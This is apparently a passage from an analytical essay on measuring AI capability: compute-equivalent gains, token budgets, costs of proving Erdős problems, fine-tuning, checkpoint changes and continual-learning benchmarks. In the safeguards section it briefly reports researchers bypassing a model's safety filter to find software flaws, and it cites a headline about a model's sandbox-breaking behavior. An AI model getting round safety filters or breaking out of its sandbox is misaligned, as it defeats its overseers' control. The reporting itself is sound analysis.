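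One of their examples is verifiers, models that rate candidate solutions so that a harness can submit the best one. Developers had trained verifiers to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, which rewarded them for approving bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Lightman and colleagues instead had people mark every step of each solution, and trained the verifier to predict those marks. The new verifier raised the share of maths problems the system solved by about 8 percentage points.

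To convert those 8 points, Davidson and colleagues looked at a larger model trained with roughly 200 times as much compute. With the older kind of verifier, the smaller model scored 52% and the larger one 72%, so 200 times the compute bought 20 points. They assumed that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. On that assumption, 8 points are worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times the training compute. The step-by-step verifier therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of about 8.

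Fine-tuning that verifier took about 0.001% of the compute used to train the underlying model. This excludes the human work of marking 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds a step.

The survey covers many techniques, and these examples give an idea of the range:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with the plain model |
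|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use five tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | the same |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | over 43 on one dataset, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Rating 100 solutions with a verifier | over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
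| Verifier trained on individual steps | about 8 on maths | 0.001% | the same as with the older verifier |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These are historical results for GPT-3, PaLM and other models of that period. They also cover more than additions to fixed weights, because every technique with a one-time cost in the table involved some further training, even if only of a separate verifier.

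### Where the measure breaks

Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers rather than running their own experiments. Those papers rarely included the models needed for step 3, so they could often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on several tests with about one-twentieth of the training compute, so they recorded a gain of "more than 20".

A lower bound can be too high here. Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different model families, so the tools may not account for the whole difference between them. The inventors of a technique also choose which tests to publish, and Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain they found on each test.

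Their second estimate of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting illustrates the problem. The first estimate used PaLM, whose largest model had been trained on too little data for its size. This made training compute look less useful and prompting look better by comparison. When they repeated the estimate with a different family of models, they found gains of between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. On an eighth, without the prompt, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the result meaningless. Most of the new tests involved less mathematics, which probably also lowered the gains.

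The most extreme figure comes from Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers. With majority voting added, its estimated gain on a set of hard maths problems was 1,200,000. To see how a number like that arises, suppose that a score rises by *b* points whenever training compute grows tenfold. The gain is then

10^((*p*\* − *p*)/*b*)

In the verifier example, *b* is about 8.7, so an 8-point improvement gives a gain of about 8. If *b* were only 2, the same improvement would give a gain of 10,000. A huge gain may therefore come from ordinary training barely helping on a particular test, rather than from a powerful enhancement. Davidson and colleagues call some of the Minerva estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line assumption is wrong. On the easier GSM8K problems, the estimated gain from the same combination of fine-tuning and voting was 6.

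The unit is also meaningless for tasks that the plain model can't attempt. For example, no amount of additional training would let a model pour a liquid without a robot.

Later studies suggest that the 2023 gains do not carry over to newer models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. They counted a problem as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On all five benchmarks, splitting the budget helped newer models less than older ones. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one.

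Extra tools don't always help either. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier test on open conjectures about number sequences, in which a basic agent with minimal tools did as well as agents that had a library of mathematics papers or could delegate work and keep a to-do list. A newer model may also do without prompting what an older one needed help to do, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. Multiplying the newer model's abilities by the gains in the 2023 table would count some of the improvement twice.

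### Whether narrow gains add up

Toolformer's tools made it much better with facts, maths and dates, but no better at translation, even though one of the five tools was a translation system. Someone who wanted a general system could keep adding tools for whatever it still did badly, but it is less clear whether the result would be general or just good at more specific tasks.

One can reasonably argue that narrow gains together amount to more general ability. People also depend on calculators and reference books, and we don't usually consider them less intelligent for it. Chain-of-thought prompting, majority voting, and agent harnesses that improve planning and error correction all help across many fields. Even a narrow technique can often be adapted to another field. For example, a developer could train a verifier for laboratory instructions as well as for maths.

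Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining enhancements would yield much less than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to check. They also did not determine how much combining enhancements would broaden a system's abilities.

Whether these gains make a system more general depends on how the results are combined. If generality means a high average across many tasks, a large gain in maths can make up for no gain in translation. If it means reaching a minimum level on every task, the maths gain doesn't count until translation improves too. The definition used here also includes tasks that the developer never prepared for. A calendar tool helps with the tasks its maker had in mind, so a collection of such tools is weak evidence of how the system would perform on others.

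A code interpreter is a better candidate for a general tool, because a model can use it to build other tools as it needs them. The model still has to recognise which tool it lacks, and we can test whether it can only if nobody supplies the tool in advance.

AISI finds that extra computing seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can with code, cyberattacks and maths, and may help less when feedback is missing, slow or noisy. Sampling several answers also works better when there is a reliable way to pick out the correct one. If most enhancements depend on checking, combining them will mainly improve areas where models are already strong, and weaker areas may need other methods.

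### Scores at different budgets

For the main part of their study, McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at AISI, gave six models the same plain harness and far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Each could submit an answer, keep working and submit again. The table shows the average improvement over the budgets that published tests typically use:

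| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Increased to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

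The two largest gains are also the least certain, with a spread of 10 or 11 points either way. The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems.

The gains for programming look small because the usual budgets are already large. In its summary of the research, AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. AISI doesn't specify whether this is in percentage points or relative terms, but the gain is probably larger mostly because it is measured from a lower starting budget. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet increasing it more than 600 times made almost no difference, at least with this harness.

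On some benchmarks, repeated attempts helped models much more when they were told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points with this feedback but by only 9 without it. Programmers can often get such feedback by running tests, but people asking expert questions usually can't, because they would need to know the answer already.

Even without feedback, a model received credit if any of its submissions was correct, whereas a user would probably take the last one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The main scores are therefore closer to *B*, the best performance anyone has shown, than to *S*, the performance a customer gets.

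Cybersecurity tests give the clearest evidence that models can appear less capable than they are when tested with small token budgets. In AISI's collection of short cyber exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates a "time horizon", which here means the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

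These horizons are rough estimates. In another post, AISI gives 12 hours as the longest task in the collection, so the 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation. AISI also reports that two recent models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon unless the two analyses used different models or methods. The finding that horizons lengthen with more tokens is easier to trust, since models run out of tokens first on long tasks.

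Newer models also gained more from large token budgets than older ones. Over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Two people could therefore test the same models on the same tasks and disagree about how fast AI is improving because one allowed more tokens.

Knowing how many tokens a task needs would help testers plan. AISI suggests thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These figures don't fit its statement that token use rises roughly in proportion to human time, which would mean that an hour-long task needs about 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not the thousand times its examples imply. The examples are best treated as very approximate until AISI publishes the full analysis.

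### Open problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős assigns a price to each attempt at a problem. Paul Erdős was a twentieth-century mathematician who posed hundreds of problems, many still unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult, all still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check the result.

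Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the first scores in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It gave each of five models one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various agent set-ups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the problems:

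| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI stresses that Astra's official score is still two out of 68, or 3%, because the extra attempts didn't follow fixed rules. But those attempts help explain the score. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, for less than $300 each time. Every success on the other three problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped those attempts before they finished. For these three problems, the budget probably mattered more than the number of tries.

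Spending more money did not solve most of the problems on the list. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at the ones that Astra never solved. In total, it spent over $220,000 to get five solutions, compared with roughly $20,000 for the two in the official run.

These costs include writing the proof in Lean, which can be much harder than writing it for human readers. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it needed a known result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. Astra may have found correct arguments for other problems but run out of money before it finished formalising them.

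Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. The total is not a score for any one model, because it includes solutions by anyone, using any method at any cost.

### The price of a capability

A claim about capability needs to include at least the budget for each attempt, the number of attempts and the success rate. The statement "Astra can solve open Erdős problems" is true but leaves out all three. Astra solved 3% of Bloom's list with one $300 attempt at each problem. With larger budgets and more attempts, it solved 7%, at an average cost of over $44,000 for each problem solved.

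The cost of the successful attempt alone can understate what a result costs. Astra's proof of problem 548 cost $363, but only one attempt in three succeeded, and nobody knew beforehand that this problem was worth trying. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies announce their mathematical successes without disclosing the failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". Repeating a result is usually cheaper once someone has shown that it is possible. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi relays a claim that Sol and Claude Fable have since proved one of Astra's results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Those models may have been able to prove it all along, but someone had to know which problem to give them.

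The October results from First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, show how quickly costs can rise as scores approach the maximum. Mathematicians supplied ten problems that they had solved but not published. Astra answered seven correctly when queried directly, for $36. A harness called ProofCouncil, also using Astra, answered nine for $1,888, so the two additional answers cost about $926 each. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, spent about $2,000, but all of its submissions contained major errors.

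Whether the higher price matters depends on who is paying. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results at large budgets indicate what a well-funded group could do, while results at small budgets show what is available to people with fewer resources. A state or a large company might pay $44,000 for a solution that a student could not afford.

A price cut can also raise a model's score. Epoch AI measures spending at each model's standard API rates, so a $300 limit covers more tokens if the developer lowers its prices. If Astra's price halved and it used the same number of tokens, its proof of problem 548 would cost about $182 and its cheaper solution to problem 1 about $203, both within the limit. Problem 571 would still be slightly over, at about $309. Astra's official score could then rise from two problems to four with no change to its weights or harness, although this would not be guaranteed,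 since it did not solve either of the extra problems every time.

First Proof's costs have already fallen. In the previous round, the direct OpenAI entry cost $117 and ProofCouncil cost $3,200, and each answered two fewer problems. The rounds used different problems, so lower prices can't explain all of the change.

To account for price, let *B*(*t*, *m*) be the best score anyone could get on date *t* using methods already shown to work and spending no more than *m* dollars at that day's prices. A price cut can raise *B*(*t*, *m*) even if nobody has found a better way to use the model. The best score with an unlimited budget stays the same, but more people can afford to reach it. Unlike *B*(*t*), *B*(*t*, *m*) can also fall, because a developer can raise its prices.

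## Changing the weights or the safeguards after release

Further training produces new weights, whereas a price cut lets customers do more with the same ones. The developer can offer the new weights under the old name. A developer can also keep the same weights and change the filters around them. Either change can make a product better or worse.

### What fine-tuning does

The simplest kind of fine-tuning starts with requests paired with good answers. A program calculates how likely the model is to produce each answer, then shifts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. Some methods freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, which takes fewer computing resources and is easy to undo.

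Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need anyone to write out the answers in full. It needs problems whose solutions a program can check:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward *r*, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

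*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the standard way to improve mathematical reasoning. In GRPO, a common version, the weight given to each attempt is

(*r* − average *r* in the group) / (standard deviation of *r* in the group)

If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The developer can use any of these methods, including on data collected while the system is in use. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on its servers, and the customer gets access to a private version without receiving the weights. The developer can reject the examples or withdraw the fine-tuned model, but it can do neither when people train an open-weight model themselves.

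### Drawing out abilities or adding them

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it already has. If fine-tuning only draws out existing abilities, a thorough enough search of the original weights could reveal them before release.

The Interconnects post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year finding more speed through aerodynamics. The post cites OLMoE, an open model its writer worked on, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions although the team left most of the initial training unchanged. It also notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked examples. A few thousand problems seem unlikely to teach a model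 mathematics from scratch.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It compares base models, which have had only their initial training, with versions that have also had reinforcement learning, using pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Across several model families, training methods and subjects, the trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when *k* was large. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained versions used.

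A made-up example shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set. Training raises that chance to 90% for three-fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves 2% of the set and the trained model 54%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 99% and the trained model only 60%. However, large values of *k* can overstate the base model's ability, because some correct answers among hundreds of attempts will be lucky guesses.

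*What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites a 2026 result by Wang and colleagues, who found that starting a base model's answer with a short cue recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning, without the training. For Qwen3, an open-weight model, one such cue was "Alright."

Two other papers from 2026 argue that reinforcement learning can add abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often fails to do this, because the model fails every attempt at the problems that most require new reasoning. It proposes a curriculum, which usually means training on easier problems before harder ones. The paper reasonably counts an ability as new only if the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

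*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build long chains of reasoning it did not have before by practising short sub-tasks it can already solve. Suppose a problem takes 30 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 4% of the time.

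Someone who thinks training only draws out existing abilities could reply that the base model already had every step and would eventually have put them together, but that is true only with an unlimited budget. Nobody can pay for a billion attempts at one problem, so on any realistic budget the trained model has a capability the base model lacked. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts to allow before saying a model can't do something.

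The evidence for the drawing-out view is strongest for standard reinforcement learning on checkable problems and weaker for other kinds of fine-tuning. Even *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* finds that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can add new patterns of reasoning. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* suggests a middle position, attributing the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make". These comparisons require access to the base model, which companies rarely provide for their leading products. Outsiders can't run them on GPT-6 Astra, so they can't tell how much its reinforcement learning added.

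### What a new version can lose

A model uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Training it on one narrow task can change weights that other tasks depend on and make the model worse at them, and nothing in the new data would reveal this. Researchers call this decline "forgetting," and developers try to prevent it by mixing examples of older skills into the new data.

The pass@*k* results are a measured case of lost breadth. When given many attempts, the trained models solved fewer problems than the base models they were trained from. They became more reliable on some problems and stopped finding solutions to others. This is milder than forgetting a whole subject, because the losses were on the same kinds of tasks the training was meant to improve.

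An early study of commercial models found larger changes in both directions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Some of their results, in per cent, were:

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composite numbers | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
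| Counting "happy numbers", a digit puzzle | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |

GPT-3.5 improved on both number tasks and got worse at combining facts, which could be a sign of forgetting. But OpenAI didn't disclose what it had changed, so the cause could be something else. GPT-4's score of 1.2% on combining facts is suspiciously low for a model that did well on medical questions. Its answers may have been in the wrong format for the software running the test.

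The prime-number result that became famous comes from the first version of the study, in which GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 primes in March and only 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that the correct answer to every question was "yes". They repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost everything prime, while the June version called almost everything composite. They concluded that all the models were guessing, and that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but there was no evidence that it had lost a capability.

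Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the revised study, which produced the scores of 84.0% and 51.1%. They chose the composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. The drop seems to show a real loss, since always guessing "prime" would score only 50%, but a rule that looked only at the last digit would score about 84%. That rule would not have helped on Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which excluded every composite with a factor below 30. The March version may have been spotting easy composites and guessing on the rest, which would explain both sets of results.

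The June version also stopped following the prompt's instruction to reason step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4, usually a bare "[No]". The instruction had raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24 points in March but made almost no difference in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a worse answer to one prompt doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability, but nobody showed that another prompt would restore the June version's performance. They also assumed that models get their capabilities from the initial training and that fine-tuning mostly draws them out or suppresses them. That assumption was safer in 2023, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning.

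The distinction may matter little to customers. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that a program built around a particular prompt can break even if a different prompt would still work. In the notation above, *S*, the performance being served, fell on these tasks. The June weights also had their own *B*, which nobody had explored much.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, had two versions, but they were not labelled by date like the snapshots Chen and colleagues compared. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier, in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to finish the simulation, and it completed 22 steps on average. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower.

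Anthropic then gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concludes that its estimate of leading AI systems' capabilities can change noticeably with later versions of a single model.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, since one success proves it if the test is sound, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it will succeed. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Even if the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance would split the nine successes between them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to reliably distinguish a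 true rate of 30% from one of 60%.

Failures prove even less, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The earlier checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower therefore doesn't show that the checkpoint couldn't finish it.

The two simulations give stronger evidence together than separately. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, equally capable models would show a gap this large across both simulations about 7% of the time, which is suggestive but does not meet the usual 5% standard. One extra success means little, as AISI's reports on GPT-5.5 show. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) relayed a first result of 2 in 10 on The Last Ones, and AISI's later post gives 3 in 10 without explaining the difference.

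Other tests make it more likely that the newer checkpoint really was better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The index puts the newer checkpoint about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead, and the older Mythos checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. The index is only partly independent of AISI's results, because it includes the average number of steps completed in AISI's simulations.

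According to Epoch AI, the weaker version was an early internal checkpoint, and the stronger one was what Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. If so, the improvement came between the test and the release, and AISI's first published result was for weights the partners never received. People who said that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview were right about the early checkpoint.

### Worse service from the same weights

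A product can also get worse even if nobody retrains the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a drop in the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. The bugs were in the systems that direct requests to machines and prepare the model to run on them. InfoQ (2025) reports that heavy demand did not cause any of them. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, which creates more opportunities for errors even when the weights are the same.

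The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 were in the harness and its settings. Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting, expecting the product to become slightly less intelligent and much faster, and thought most users would benefit. When users complained, it added notices on how to raise the setting, but most people kept the default. Performance at a model's best setting is therefore a poor measure of what customers get if few of them choose it.

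The bug that cleared old reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the surrounding repositories, and the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Small losses are hard to detect in tests too. Suppose a change to the system prompt lowers a success rate from 70% to 67%, similar to the 3% drop Anthropic eventually found. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 4,000 independent trials of each version, although running both on the same tasks would reduce the number. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

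### When the filter sets the limit

Developers design safeguards to lower a model's performance on certain tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Fable doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, and is designed to give worse answers about building leading AI models.

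Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. When Fable returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocks the researchers' method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

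Anthropic doesn't report any change to Fable's weights during those three weeks. *S* fell to zero and then recovered, but stayed lower for some routine coding work. The underlying model's *B* did not change.

A classifier can't separate safe and dangerous requests perfectly, so Anthropic sets it to block many requests that are probably safe, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a small gap in the filter will then usually reach only harmless material. The margin also makes Fable less useful in a wider area than the one Anthropic is worried about.

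Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 for the June release. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Fable found in Amazon's report, so the block doesn't necessarily deprive users of that ability. It does keep them from getting Fable's help with similar requests.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share a model. Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests that are blocked on Fable, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A customer who uses only Fable 5.2 may therefore receive answers from three sets of weights.

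Suppose the filter blocks a share *b* of the requests in some field, and the blocked requests are no harder than the rest. The product's average score in that field is then

(1 − *b*) × (new model's score) + *b* × (fallback model's score)

If the new model scores 90%, the fallback scores 60% and the filter sends half the requests to the fallback, the product scores 75% overall. If the product refuses those requests instead, and refusals count as failures, it scores 45%. The public version of GPT-6 Astra is closer to the second case for advanced cyber requests, which it refuses.

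Safeguards can make a product less general than its weights. Blocking one field barely changes an average across hundreds, but it is enough to make the product fail a standard that sets a minimum for every field. The weights may still pass, because a model can retain an ability that the product blocks.

Safeguards can also loosen. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the newer safeguards are just as robust. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If people were making similar requests, Fable 5.2 was answering more of them, so the product could do more, apart from any improvement in the model. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a fall in blocks doesn't show how many of the newly answered requests were harmless.

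### When it is still the same system

A model's name does not reliably identify its weights. The name Mythos Preview covers two sets of weights, while Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same weights. When Chen and colleagues wrote about the same LLM service changing over time, they put "same" in quotation marks.

They also measured how much each model had changed by counting how often its two versions gave different answers to the same question. On the prime number test, GPT-4 changed 63% of its answers between March and June, and GPT-3.5 changed 60%. GPT-3.5 became much more accurate over the same period. An update can therefore improve the average score and still break a program that depended on particular answers.

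Changed answers alone don't show that a system has changed, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. A fair comparison would first measure that variation, then check whether the two versions differ by more. Even then, the result would apply only to the tasks tested. GPT-3.5, for example, looked almost unchanged on the medical questions.

Laws on modified models have to specify which changes create a new system, and the answer has to fall between two extremes. If any change to the configuration counted, Claude Code would become a new system every time Anthropic edited a line of its prompt, and almost every published score would be out of date. If a system stayed the same for as long as its developer kept the name, the two Mythos Preview checkpoints would be one system.

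It is more useful to ask what a particular claim depends on. Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones with one set of weights and a certain harness and token budget. Adding a filter would not change that result, but a new checkpoint would need its own test. The claim that public Astra refuses to write exploits depends on its trained refusals and the filters around it, so OpenAI could make that claim false without changing the weights. A customer's claim that an application works depends on the whole configuration, including parts the customer can't see.

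## Learning from use

In the cases so far, somebody outside the system changed it. People mostly get better at a job by doing it. The AI equivalent is continual learning, in which a system keeps skills or knowledge from one task and uses them in later ones.

A product can improve for months without learning anything from its own work. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the usual pattern, in which someone patches the prompt after a mistake and closes the ticket, and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back. The system may collect logs the whole time and be no better on day 500 than on day one. The patches may raise *S*, the performance a customer gets, but they reflect what the developers learned. To find out what the system itself has learned, a tester has to run it on the same work with and without its accumulated experience, and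 change nothing else.

### Notes or new weights

A harness can store experience outside the model as notes, programs or "skills" (saved routines and instructions for a kind of task) and add them to the model's input later. In the notation above, this changes *s* and leaves *w* fixed. The other way to learn from use is to train the model on examples made from records of the system's work, which updates the weights, *w*.

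Karten's *Continual Harness* gives an example of the first route on the ARC-AGI-3 games. While Gemini 3.1 Pro plays, a second model call periodically rereads the record of the game and rewrites the player's instructions, notes and saved routines. Each note has a confidence level, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for something repeatedly confirmed. This harness scored 20.5% on the public games, and 62% of its actions came from saved routines. Hermes, another harness running the same model, finished more levels (70 against 64) but scored only 8.3% because it used far more actions. It kept writing similar programs from scratch and almost never saved one. Each game was a single run, so the result shows learning within a game but not from one game to the next.

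Notes take little compute to produce, and a person can read or delete them, but they help only if the model receives the right one at the right time. New weights affect every answer without any lookup, but they take more compute to produce, and the training can damage other skills.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments. They repeat errors and struggle with outdated information. The paper also distinguishes between whether an agent can retrieve what it stored and whether its work gets better.

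### What agents keep between sessions

Commercial products already retain some information. ChatGPT and Codex, for example, use "Memories" to carry context from one chat to later ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), another benchmark for agents that learn from experience, cites a page about this feature.

The insides of open-source agents are easier to inspect. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, traced what three of them store and how it gets back to the model:

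| Harness | Kept for later sessions | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent | files, plus entries that the agent explicitly saves as "global" | a short list at the start of each session, or a search |
| Hermes | skill files and two memory files, one of them about the user | the memory files and an index of skills go into every session's instructions |
| OpenClaw | notes, skills and a searchable record of past conversations | one main memory file and a list of skills at the start, or a search |

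All three store text or code and don't change the model's weights. In Prime Agent, lessons the agent doesn't mark as global are lost when the session ends.

### A stream of returning puzzles

Lenton and colleagues built Continual-ARC to compare the two routes on one scale. Most of their experiments use ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid puzzles with a hidden rule. A generator can produce any number of new grids for the same rule, so a puzzle can be repeated on grids where its old answer doesn't help.

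The stream has 25 rules, and each comes up eight times, for 200 puzzles in total. New rules keep arriving during the first half. The gap before a rule returns is usually short, with a median of 5 puzzles, but it can be as long as 141. For each puzzle:

1. The learner sees a label for the rule and an input grid.
2. It can submit an answer, and the software replies only "correct" or "incorrect". A wrong answer costs 1.
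3. It can ask for a demonstration, a worked pair of grids for the same rule, which also costs 1.
4. The puzzle ends with a correct answer or the eighth wrong one. A learner that fails pays the full budget of 16, however few demonstrations it requested.

After the stream, the testers freeze the learner and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. The "seen" test has new puzzles for the 25 rules from the stream. The "held-out" test has 100 rules that never appeared in the stream.

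The control is the same learner on the same puzzles with its memory wiped before each one. Let *U* be the average share of the budget that the learner spends and *U*₀ the share that its wiped version spends. Perfect memory would pay the wiped version's price the first time a rule appears and nothing after that. If that comes to *U*\* on average, the most that any memory could save is Λ = *U*₀ − *U*\*. The share learned during the stream is

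*L* = (*U*₀ − *U*)/Λ

and the share saved on a later test is

*S* = (*U*₀ − *U*)/*U*₀

This *S* is separate from *S*(*t*), the performance being served. It is written below as *S*-seen or *S*-held, depending on the test.

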